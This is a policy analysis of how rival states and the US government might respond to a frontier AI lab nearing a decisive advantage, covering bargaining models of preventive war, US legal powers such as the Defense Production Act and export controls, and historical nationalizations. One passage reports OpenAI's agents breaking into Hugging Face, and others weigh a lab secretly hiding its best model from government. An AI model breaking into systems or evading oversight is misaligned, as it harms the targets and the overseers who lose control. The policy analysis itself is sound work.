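Other strategists prefer not to rely on threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend that, however AI progresses, the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter hostile AI-enabled weapons. If rivals did the same, a lab's lead would give it less power over them.

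### Why a country might fight before it has to

Wars are expensive, so two countries that agree on who would win should usually prefer a deal. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained one reason they may still fight. A country that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, which is called a commitment problem. Its rival may then start a preventive war to stop it from getting stronger.

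Suppose, for example, that the United States and China are dividing something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and war would cost each of them 15, so China can expect 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting now. If an American lab succeeds, China's chance of winning a later war falls to 10%, and it will have to settle for a share of about 10 without a fight. Since 10 is less than 35, China prefers to fight now. In general, a country prefers preventive war when the share it expects after its rival's gain is less than its expected share from fighting today minus the cost of war.

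If the United States promised to leave China 45 forever and kept its promise, both countries would do better than in a war. China would get 45 instead of 35, and the United States would get 55, which is also more than it could expect from fighting. But the United States would have to keep the promise after becoming strong enough to take 90, and nobody could force it to.

China wouldn't be certain that the lab would succeed. If it expected to end up with 10 with probability p and otherwise keep its 50, waiting would be worth 50 − 40p, which falls below 35 only if p is more than 37.5%. So reassurance can help without being perfect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about American promises. These promises would be hard to make credible to adversaries who were very confident that the United States would get a decisive advantage and use it against them, but they could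 keep less certain adversaries from starting a war.

The losses from war matter just as much. If they rose to 60 because both sides had nuclear weapons, China would expect −10 from fighting and would rather accept the 10. Sabotage could still be attractive. If China would lose 5 by trying it and had a 50% chance of stopping the lab permanently, it could expect (50 + 10)/2 − 5 = 25, which is better than 10. But a one-in-four chance of setting off a war, with losses of 60, would cancel that advantage. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a nuclear-armed rival would be much more likely to try sabotage than to start a war, and that its decision to try sabotage would depend heavily on how likely it thought escalation was.

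In his chapter in the RAND collection, Fearon doubts that a country with nuclear weapons would ever end up with so small a share. An attacker attempting a disarming first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, and could not test the strike beforehand. Even a good missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If AI left China with 40 instead of 10 in the example, it would have no reason to fight, since fighting would get it only 35.

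Fearon argues that a nuclear state can answer threats against its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival has less reason to attack the lab early and less reason to obey it later. A lab that tried to make China or Russia shut down its own AI projects would face that risk, so a pivotal act against them would have to work without coercion, or so fast and quietly that they couldn't respond.

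Leaders may not accept Fearon's argument, though, and they act on what they believe. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a country that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, but notes that its government has less influence over this than the companies, which exaggerate to attract investment. When executives tell investors that their products will transform the balance of power, the Chinese government hears it too.

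Other arguments point toward a milder response. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war. But the paper expects states to be more willing to risk nuclear war if a rival's intelligence explosion becomes evident, and compares this to the risks the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) expects some countries to see AI development as a winner-take-all contest and others to see it as an ordinary technology race. According to Mueller, China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use.

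The leading country might also start a war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether countries could go to war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to others. A government that reasoned this way would use its lab's AI as a weapon in that war, whatever the lab had planned.

### When the target is a private company

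The example treated the United States and its lab as one player. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) does much the same when it describes the race between the United States and China as a trust dilemma. If both governments think that superintelligence could start a war, escape control or upset their own political systems, each would prefer that neither build it. But either will go ahead if it expects the other to. A private lab complicates this, because Washington might sincerely choose restraint while a company in California carried on, and China would then see the United States as breaking its word.

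Nobody can make fully reliable promises on the lab's behalf. Its chief executive can promise to share safety research and not to threaten anyone, but the board can fire him and the government can overrule him. The government can sign a treaty, but it can keep the treaty only if it knows what the lab is doing and can stop it. If the lab became strong enough to defy the government, the government's promises about it would be worthless, and a rival would want the promises to cover that situation.

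Bostrom's plan to sell shares to strategic rivals would give them a stake in the lab's success, though the host government could still take over the company. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They think companies would join to get government resources and avoid losing lucrative markets. But they assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, so their argument doesn't cover a lab that is far ahead.

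Private ownership makes little difference to deterrence against the most violent attacks, because a missile strike on a data center in Virginia is an attack on the United States whoever owns the building. Mueller thinks American military power may do much to discourage large attacks, but that below some threshold an attacker would run little risk of a nuclear response. Stealing model weights or covertly sabotaging a training run would probably fall below that threshold. If the data center were in another country, deterrence would also depend on whether the attacker expected the United States to defend an American company's property there.

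A lab that had hidden its plans from its own government would be in an even weaker position. The president might learn about the secret project and the foreign attack on the same day, and might be unwilling to risk a war to avenge a company that had deceived him. He could instead seize what was left of the lab or privately thank the attacker.

A rival would probably not believe that the host government was uninvolved. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington treats frontier AI as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every tie between a lab and the US government as evidence of containment. That would be reasonable, since the National Security Agency is reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A lab could cut such ties to try to prove its independence, but it would lose some of the government's protection.

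Mueller raises the opposite possibility that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI built by a private lab. This could calm them, because the American military would be slower to benefit, or alarm them, because they would have nobody to bargain with. Sarah Kreps warns in the same collection that commercial development weakens the signals governments send each other and that a company's mistake could set off an escalation neither government chose.

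OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly including China. Its inspectors could report a lab's activities to rival governments more credibly than the lab or its host government could. They would also end the secrecy that some lab-led plans need.

### Countries without a frontier lab

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some say over how companies deploy their models. Such a place has almost no leverage over a lab that keeps its best model for internal use. The paper also cites a critic, Leicht, who argues that using these countries' domestic rules to constrain frontier development was always marginal and is now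 counterproductive.

A few middle powers have more direct leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Cutting off supplies would slow a lab over several years but would barely affect one that needed only nine more months. Both also depend on the United States for their security. A country that hosts some of the lab's data centers could act faster by cutting their power.

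Russia has nuclear weapons but a weak domestic AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries in this position might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rival projects or stealing the best models. They would then be choosing between submission and war. Fearon's argument suggests that Russia would have a less desperate option, which is to keep its nuclear deterrent and refuse to be coerced.

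Most middle powers can neither win the race nor threaten the winner. *The Manhattan Trap* models a race between two players that might both hope to win. A third country that expects to lose no matter who wins gives up very little by supporting a ban, and could gain a great deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence, but a moratorium would be hard to secure. Brundage thinks that sanctions work best when many countries impose them together. A coalition that included China or the United States could put serious pressure on the country hosting the lab. Without either, its members could mostly just withhold chips, markets and electricity, which would only work if the lab still needed them.

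## What United States law allows the government to do to a lab

The US government can act against an American lab without espionage or military force, but it needs legal authority. Congress has never passed a law about a company approaching a decisive strategic advantage, so officials would have to rely on statutes written for other purposes, many of them during the Cold War. Some of these could force a lab to act within days. Others are slow or cover only part of a lab's work, and a judge might block the use of any of them.

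### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help supply the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles are still in force.

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the law's strongest powers. The president can move the government's orders to the front of a company's queue, require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defense requires. According to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), agencies regularly use the first power, including for software. The other two are largely untested. The allocation power is broadly worded, and the government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely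 used it since.

Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that the military can't get what it needs in any other way without badly disrupting that market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). A contract with one lab probably wouldn't require these findings, but rationing AI chips would. Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

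Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government offer loans, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that national defense depends on. The sums are too small to buy control of a lab. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for all its work under the Act in fiscal year 2027, which would buy about 6% of a lab worth $500 billion.

Title VII lets the government gather information. President Biden used this power in his 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their training of very powerful models, their safety test results and their model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the statutory power remained, and a president could sign a similar order at any time. For a lab that was hiding its best model, this might be the most dangerous part of the Act. The lab would have to reveal the model or break the law, and if it revealed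 the model, officials could choose which of their other powers to use.

### Three demands a government could make

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein, writing about that threat, argues that what the law allows depends on exactly what the government demands.

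The easiest demand to defend is priority access to a model that the lab already sells, because the government gets the same product as everyone else, only sooner. The lab would have to give up some computing capacity, which could hurt if it was trying to fit years of safety work into a lead of a few months.

The law is much less clear on a demand for the same model without usage limits. The government could argue that it is only asking for different terms on an existing product, because the model's weights and abilities are the same whatever the contract says. The lab could answer that its limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. The Act's regulations help the lab a little, because a company may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs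 otherwise. But the allocation power lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, and Rozenshtein thinks this breadth arguably favors the government.

The third demand is forced retraining, in which the government orders the lab to remove the safety behavior it trained into the model. A retrained model looks like a new product, and some agencies believe they can make companies accept contracts for products they don't normally make. Baker replies that a law with that effect ought to state it clearly. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item.

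The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple's help, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. Courts might still refuse to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

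The same reasoning gives some protection to a lab that keeps its best model for internal use. The lab doesn't supply that model to anyone, so it could argue that the government was ordering a product outside its business. A lab that had paused would have an even better argument against an order to train the next model, which wouldn't exist yet. The Act is therefore weakest against a refusal to train, which is the refusal a safety-minded lab would care about most. The lab's computers have less protection, because the Act's allocation power covers facilities. A president who couldn't make the lab train a new model might try to assign its chips to a company that would.

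A lab that received such an order would probably obey under protest, because disobeying carries criminal penalties, and ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days.

### The Act's expiry date

Most provisions of the Defense Production Act are temporary, and Congress has recently extended them for only months at a time. They expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived them in November, through January 30, 2026. The annual defense law then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

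The latest extension is shorter still, keeping the Act in force only through December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2 ends the same day (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). In the last week of November, Congress still had to choose between full-year funding bills and another stopgap (Breaking Defense, relayed in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), a short extension into January or March 2027 is one of the most likely outcomes.

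At the start of December 2026, the Defense Production Act was in force but due to expire in less than two weeks. If it lapsed, the president would lose the Title I powers and the power to gather information. A few sections never expire, including the one on reviewing foreign investment in American companies. A lab would be unwise to count on a lapse, since Congress could revive the Act in a single vote and would have a strong reason to do so if a lab alarmed its members.

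### Export controls and emergency economic powers

Export controls can take effect faster than most orders under the Defense Production Act. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has protected status such as asylum. A letter about a lab's newest model could cut off foreign customers and stop some of the lab's foreign researchers from accessing its weights on the same day.

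A lab would have some legal arguments against this. Older Commerce Department guidance on cloud computing suggests that letting foreigners use software on a company's own servers is different from exporting the software, but the government still applied export controls to model access in June 2026. The statute exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary court review of agency action, so a lab would have to argue that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

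Export controls don't clearly let the government stop a lab from training or using a model in the United States with American staff. They also don't cover information that a company publishes. Of all the forms of lab-led exit, they would therefore obstruct publishing a safety method the least. A lab might need a license to share the method privately with a few foreign competitors.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it against a lab's foreign investors, customers and data centers. It would be a serious obstacle to Bostrom's plan to sell shares in an AGI company around the world. The act doesn't cover purely domestic transactions, and it exempts informational materials. Judges relied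 on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

### Exclusion and secrecy

Two statutes let the government refuse to buy from a company it considers a supply chain risk. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. It has to notify Congress and find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Under 41 U.S.C. 4713, agencies across the government can exclude a supplier from information technology contracts. They normally have to give the supplier 30 days to respond, but they can act sooner when the need is urgent. Anthropic went to court over its exclusion in 2026.

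Exclusion takes away revenue without forcing a lab to do anything or stopping its research. A lab that wanted to stay out of military work might welcome it, as long as its other customers stayed. Rozenshtein points out that the Pentagon's positions in the Anthropic dispute were hard to reconcile, because it called the company a supply chain risk while threatening to force it to supply technology on the grounds that it was essential to national defense. A judge could hold that contradiction against the government if it tried both tools at once.

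Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can issue a secrecy order to stop an inventor from publishing or disclosing an invention described in a patent application, but a lab can avoid this by not applying for a patent. The executive order on classified information covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, so officials ordinarily can't classify a private lab's research. That protection weakens if the lab does the research under a government contract. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, restricts information about nuclear weapon design regardless of who produced it, and Congress could write a similar law for AI.

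### Taking the lab itself

The main case on presidential seizures is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute he relied on gave him the power to do so.

Lower courts now rely mostly on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president has the most power when Congress has authorized his action, and the least when he acts against Congress's will. If Congress has been silent, whether he has the power may depend more on events than on legal theory. A president who seized a lab on his own authority would argue that Congress had been silent because it had never considered superintelligence. The lab's lawyers would reply that Congress had considered seizures. Title II of the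 original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act, an older law still in force, the president can order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses to supply them, he can take immediate possession of its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. This is the closest thing in current law to hard nationalization. It would fit a lab awkwardly, because the provision covers "articles or materials" and it is unclear whether a model is either, and because labs rent many of their data centers. A lab could also keep possession of its buildings by accepting the order, though it would then have to supply the military.

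Eminent domain, the government's power to take property for public use, works quickly for land. When a statute authorizes the government to acquire a site, it can file a declaration in court, deposit the estimated price and become the owner that day. Those statutes don't cover a company's shares or model weights, so the government would need Congress to authorize a complete takeover.

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the market price, for property it takes. The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under this clause, and a lab's unpublished weights would probably qualify. But the clause protects shareholders' money more than the lab's plans for its model, because courts won't normally stop a taking that a statute permits if the owners can sue for payment afterwards. The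 lab could win hundreds of billions of dollars years after officials had put its model to other uses.

### Other grounds for blocking the government

Judges could also reject a broad reading of an old statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an executive agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance needs clear permission from Congress. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. It would be a strong argument against using the Defense Production Act to direct a lab's whole research program, but a weak one against an order for priority access. The government would reply that the Act is explicitly about directing the economy, so Congress intended some compulsion. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has also argued that the doctrine should not apply in national security cases.

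The First Amendment matters most when the government interferes with what a lab publishes or trains its model to express. If training decisions are like an editor's choices, forced retraining makes the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends. A lab that wanted to publish a safety method would have a stronger claim, because courts strongly disfavor orders that block publication in advance. A lab that used a secret model for its own research would have a weak free speech claim, because the model's output would not reach anyone outside the company.

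A court victory might come too late to protect a lab. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills less than eight weeks after it began, which is fast for that court, and the owners got back the same mills they had lost. If the government held a lab for eight weeks, officials could copy the weights, and rivals might catch up while the staff were locked out. An emergency order from a trial judge in the first days would help the lab much more than a victory two months later, but judges would be reluctant to issue one if the president told them in a sealed filing that the model could defeat the country's defenses.

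### Bills in Congress

Congress could give the president clearer powers, and some senators have already considered the most extreme one, nationalization. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department. The department would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization." A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which The Cairo Review discusses, uses the same phrase. Both bills call only for options and wouldn't authorize anyone to take over a lab, but a department that had written a plan for Congress would have a draft ready in a crisis.

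By late August 2026, no committee had yet debated and amended the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to do so in September. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems. Axios reported that Congress had still passed no new AI law by the start of December.

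Another proposal, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but let the president use its Title I powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. In June, Davidson (2026) offered a version for the annual defense bill in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. That version would cap government control of a material's civilian distribution at one year, with one possible extension of 180 days. It would also keep the government's total holding in any company below 15% when it buys shares under the Act, which would prevent it from nationalizing a company through such purchases. The maximum fine for disobeying Title I would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

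These limits would protect a lab less than they seem to. Presidents often declare national emergencies, and a lab near a decisive advantage would be a stronger reason than most to declare one. One year is also longer than the longest lead Greenblatt gives a lone company.

Any of these bills that do not pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so different people will decide which bills get a hearing.

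### Pressure without an order

The government may never need to test most of these powers in court. Baker observes that having a power available can give the government enough leverage to get a result through consultation, without using it. Rozenshtein applies this to the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, which only had to be credible enough to change the company's behavior. Legal uncertainty can help the government, because an executive who might lose in court, or go to prison, has a reason to settle. A lab racing to finish its safety work would have more reason than most to settle, since even a lawsuit it won would use up its lead.

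The table gives a rough comparison. The times are for a government that has already decided to act.

| Power | What it can compel | Time to take effect | Likely challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title I priority order | Early access to a product the lab already sells | Days to weeks | Weak; the power is well established |
| Title I compelled contract or allocation | Possibly a model without usage limits, or use of the lab's computers; retraining is doubtful | Days to weeks, unless a court blocks it | New product outside the Act; major questions; First Amendment for retraining |
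| Title VII information order | Reports on training, tests and weights | Weeks, or longer if the government writes a detailed rule | The demand exceeds the Act's purpose |
| Export controls | An end to access by foreign customers and some foreign staff | The day the lab receives a letter | The department exceeded its powers; First Amendment |
| Emergency economic powers | A freeze on dealings with foreign investors, customers or suppliers | Immediately after a declaration and order | Purely domestic activity; informational materials |
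| Procurement exclusion | Nothing directly; the lab loses government business | Days if urgent, otherwise about a month | No real supply chain risk; retaliation |
| Invention secrecy order | Silence about an invention in a patent application | On receipt of the order | Seldom arises, since a lab can avoid filing |
| Selective Service Act seizure | Possession of a plant after the lab refuses a military order | Days after the refusal | A model isn't an article or material |
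| Eminent domain | Sale of land and buildings; shares or weights only under a new law | Days for land, at least weeks for a new law | No statute authorizes it; the price |
| Seizure without a statute | Control of the lab until a court ends it | Immediately | *Youngstown* |

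## Historical cases of governments taking control of private strategic technology

Presidents have used several of these powers on private companies, and other governments have used similar ones. Past cases give some idea of how fast officials move, which tools they choose and what happens to the owners. But the sample is biased, because historians write about the industries that governments took over and rarely about the inventions that officials looked at and left alone. The transistor, which officials left alone, and public cryptography, which they largely failed to control, partly correct for this bias.

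### Railroads, radio and telephones in the First World War

The US government took control of three private industries within sixteen months of entering the war in April 1917.

The first case was radio, whose stations the president could close or take over in wartime under the Radio Act of 1912. Woodrow Wilson did so on the day the United States declared war in 1917, and the Navy was running the stations by the next day (Howeth, 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*). *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how the Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its network, closed the others and made amateurs take down their antennas. Navy control also sped up the technology's development. Several companies held patents on parts of the vacuum tube, so none of them could legally build a good one. Franklin Roosevelt, then a senior Navy official,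 ended the deadlock by promising to protect manufacturers from patent claims.

The US government took over the railroads in the First World War only after the companies had tried to run them jointly. Railroad executives formed a board for this purpose in April 1917, but it couldn't unify the lines or raise enough money, and traffic to the Atlantic ports nearly brought the network to a halt. In early December the federal railroad regulator reported the problem to Congress. President Wilson announced the takeover on December 26 and took control two days later, under a clause in a 1916 army funding law. His proclamation promised the owners their average income from the previous three years and left their boards, officers and employees in place under a federal director (Wilson, 1917).

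Most railroad owners were happy with government control. They received just over $1 billion in payments, according to Financial History (2024), and no longer had to compete with each other. Their customers were less happy, because the government raised rates by 28% and still ran a large deficit. The companies got their railroads back in March 1920.

Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted the government to own the telephone system since 1913. World War I and a threatened strike by telegraph operators gave him the opportunity, and the government took over the telephone companies on July 31, 1918. AT&T, the largest of them, cooperated and received generous terms. A year later the government gave the system back, partly because rate increases had made its control unpopular. Frontier AI needs heavy investment and its technology changes quickly, and Janson and Yoo conclude that governments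 have trouble running industries with these traits.

### How the Navy helped create RCA

After the war, the Navy tried to keep permanent control of radio. The New York Herald (1918) reported that the Navy had bought enough private stations to raise its total from 58 to 111. Members of Congress were angry that it had done this without their consent, and in January 1919 a House committee unanimously shelved the bill that would have given the Navy a monopoly.

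Navy officers then got much of what they wanted without a law. General Electric had developed the best long-distance transmitter then available, and the British company Marconi was offering more than $3 million for 24 of them. On March 29, General Electric gave the Navy the full details of the sale. On April 7 and 8, two officers met the company's directors in New York. The officers had no legal order, but they argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly on world communications, appealed to the directors' patriotism and told one director that Wilson was personally interested. The directors voted to end the talks with Marconi, although General Electric had spent over $1 million on a machine that now had no obvious buyer.

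Navy officers suggested that General Electric start its own radio company, and it asked for a government-granted monopoly in return. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels hesitated, so General Electric went ahead without one. It bought out Marconi's American subsidiary, whose British owners sold partly because they believed Congress might ban foreign control. The new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), began in October 1919. Its charter required directors to be American citizens and limited foreigners to 20% of the voting stock. A naval officer attended board meetings, at the board's invitation, to present the government's views.

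RCA is probably the best historical model for soft nationalization of an AI lab. The company remained private and profitable, and the government got a seat in the boardroom and an effective veto over foreign ownership. Foreigners together could own at most 20% of it. Bostrom's plan for an AGI company would let a single foreign country buy that much, so a government that felt about AI as Wilson's did about radio would reject the plan.

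Howeth reports that RCA's chairman, Owen Young, later said he knew of no department that could speak with authority on radio. Officials got their way despite this confusion, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026.

### Atomic energy, 1939 to 1946

Albert Einstein's letter of August 1939 about a uranium bomb took two months to reach President Roosevelt. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first but changed his mind the next morning, and he had set up a committee by October 19. Aschenbrenner describes a slow start, and the Army did not take charge of the bomb project until the summer of 1942.

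The Army had almost no private atomic industry to seize for the Manhattan Project. It hired companies to build and run its plants, including DuPont, which accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs. Officials worried more about inventions. Secretary of War Henry Stimson said that everyone on the project had to sign over their invention rights to the government (Picker 2014). The physicist Leo Szilard had filed for a patent on nuclear chain reactions before the project began, and he fought the government for compensation (WVIA 2008). The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* describes the government's efforts as a secret attempt to monopolize patents on nuclear weapons and energy.

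In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress gave a new federal commission ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. The commission paid anyone who had previously owned some. Inventors had 60 days to report any discovery useful for making such material. The act also voided patents on weapons and compensated their holders. Passing nuclear secrets to a foreign country could bring the death penalty.

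The commission also owned every plant that made fissionable material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could do research below that threshold with small amounts of material lent by the government. They could run the larger plants only as contractors, with frequent inspections and FBI checks on their staff. Congress could follow a similar template for AI by letting companies sell ordinary models and reserving for the state any system above a certain level of ability. Lawmakers would find that level much harder to define than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

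Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954. In August 1964 it also let them own fissionable material, which the government could still regulate, according to the legal notes on CustomsMobile.

### The transistor and the steel mills

Scientists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, built the first transistor in December 1947. On June 23, 1948, Bell Labs demonstrated it to military officers, who could have asked for secrecy. They didn't, and Bell Labs announced the transistor to the press a week later.

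The military then paid for much of the early development and bought many of the first transistors, while AT&T licensed the technology widely, partly because the Justice Department had sued it for monopoly in 1949. The case is weak evidence that an AI lab would benefit from telling the government early, because the officers were judging a fragile amplifier. A system able to do the work of the lab's whole research staff would be much more obviously important to officials who saw it demonstrated.

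In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The steelworkers' union gave notice on April 4 that it would strike on April 9. Truman seized the mills on April 8 and ordered the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. The companies went to court within hours and won on June 2.

Two years earlier, Truman had seized railroads to prevent a strike, under an order titled *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*. He kept control of them for almost two years. The order relied on the 1916 law that Wilson had used, which covered transportation. The emergency was similar when Truman seized the steel mills, but no statute fitted that seizure.

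### Public cryptography

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) had little competition in advanced cryptography in the United States. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets two people who have never met agree on a secret code over an open line. The following July, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing such work might break arms export laws. In April 1978, the government put secrecy orders on two inventors of encryption devices. Gross, an economist, considers compulsory secrecy one of a patent office's most imposing powers, but the government withdrew both orders within the year because the inventors protested publicly.

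The NSA next persuaded researchers to submit papers for voluntary review, but this didn't cover people outside academia. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but give the government copies of the keys. AT&T agreed to use it, but hardly anyone else wanted it.

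The government had more success with export licenses. Throughout the 1990s, American companies sold weaker encryption abroad than at home, until officials relaxed most of the rules in January 2000. The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption by years but did not prevent it. As with these researchers' work, the government would find it hard to restrict a safety method once a lab had published it.

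### British Steel, Nexperia and Intel in 2025

The British case began on March 27, 2025, when British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, started consulting staff on closing its blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Jingye then stopped buying enough raw materials to keep them running, and a blast furnace that cools down may never restart. Parliament returned from its Easter break on Saturday, April 12, and passed a law that day that let ministers direct the company. Jingye kept ownership, and the government was still directing the company at the end of the year.

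The Dutch government's control over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips, led to retaliation. Nexperia belonged to the Chinese group Wingtech, which was on an American trade blacklist. In June 2025, American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid the same restrictions. On September 30, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to give himself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, citing fears that the company was moving technology and money out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive in early October.

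On October 4, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers warned of shortages within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. The minister suspended his order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it, although the court's measures continued. Bostrom's idea of protecting an AGI company by spreading its data centers abroad might therefore work, but a government may not take the threat of foreign retaliation seriously until after it has acted.

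The U.S. government obtained a stake in Intel without taking the company over. On August 7, 2025, President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his investments in China. Tan visited the White House four days later. On August 22, Intel agreed to give the government 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that the company was already due to receive. Tan kept his job, and the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

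### How long the governments took

The table counts from the event that made officials act, which is partly a matter of judgment.

| Case | Setting | Trigger | Government action | Interval | Company's response | End of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radio | War | Declaration of war, April 6, 1917 | Navy control under the 1912 Radio Act, April 7 | 1 day | Marconi opposed a permanent monopoly | March 1920 |
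| US railroads | War | Regulator's report, early December 1917 | Control under a 1916 law, December 28 | 3 to 4 weeks | Mostly welcomed it | March 1920 |
| US telephones | War | Strike call for July 8, 1918 | Control by the Post Office, July 31 | 23 days | AT&T cooperated | August 1919 |
| General Electric and RCA | After the armistice | Details of the Marconi sale, March 29, 1919 | Persuasion without a legal order, April 8 | 10 days | Dropped the sale and founded RCA | The Navy never took control |
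| Atomic energy | War, then peace | Einstein's letter, August 2, 1939 | State monopoly by statute, August 1, 1946 | 7 years (3 to the Army project) | Worked as contractors | Eased in 1954 and 1964 |
| Transistor | Peace | Demonstration to the military, June 23, 1948 | None | None by the announcement on June 30 | Licensed it widely | None needed |
| US steel | War | Strike notice, April 4, 1952 | Presidential seizure, April 8 | 4 days | Sued at once | June 2, 1952 |
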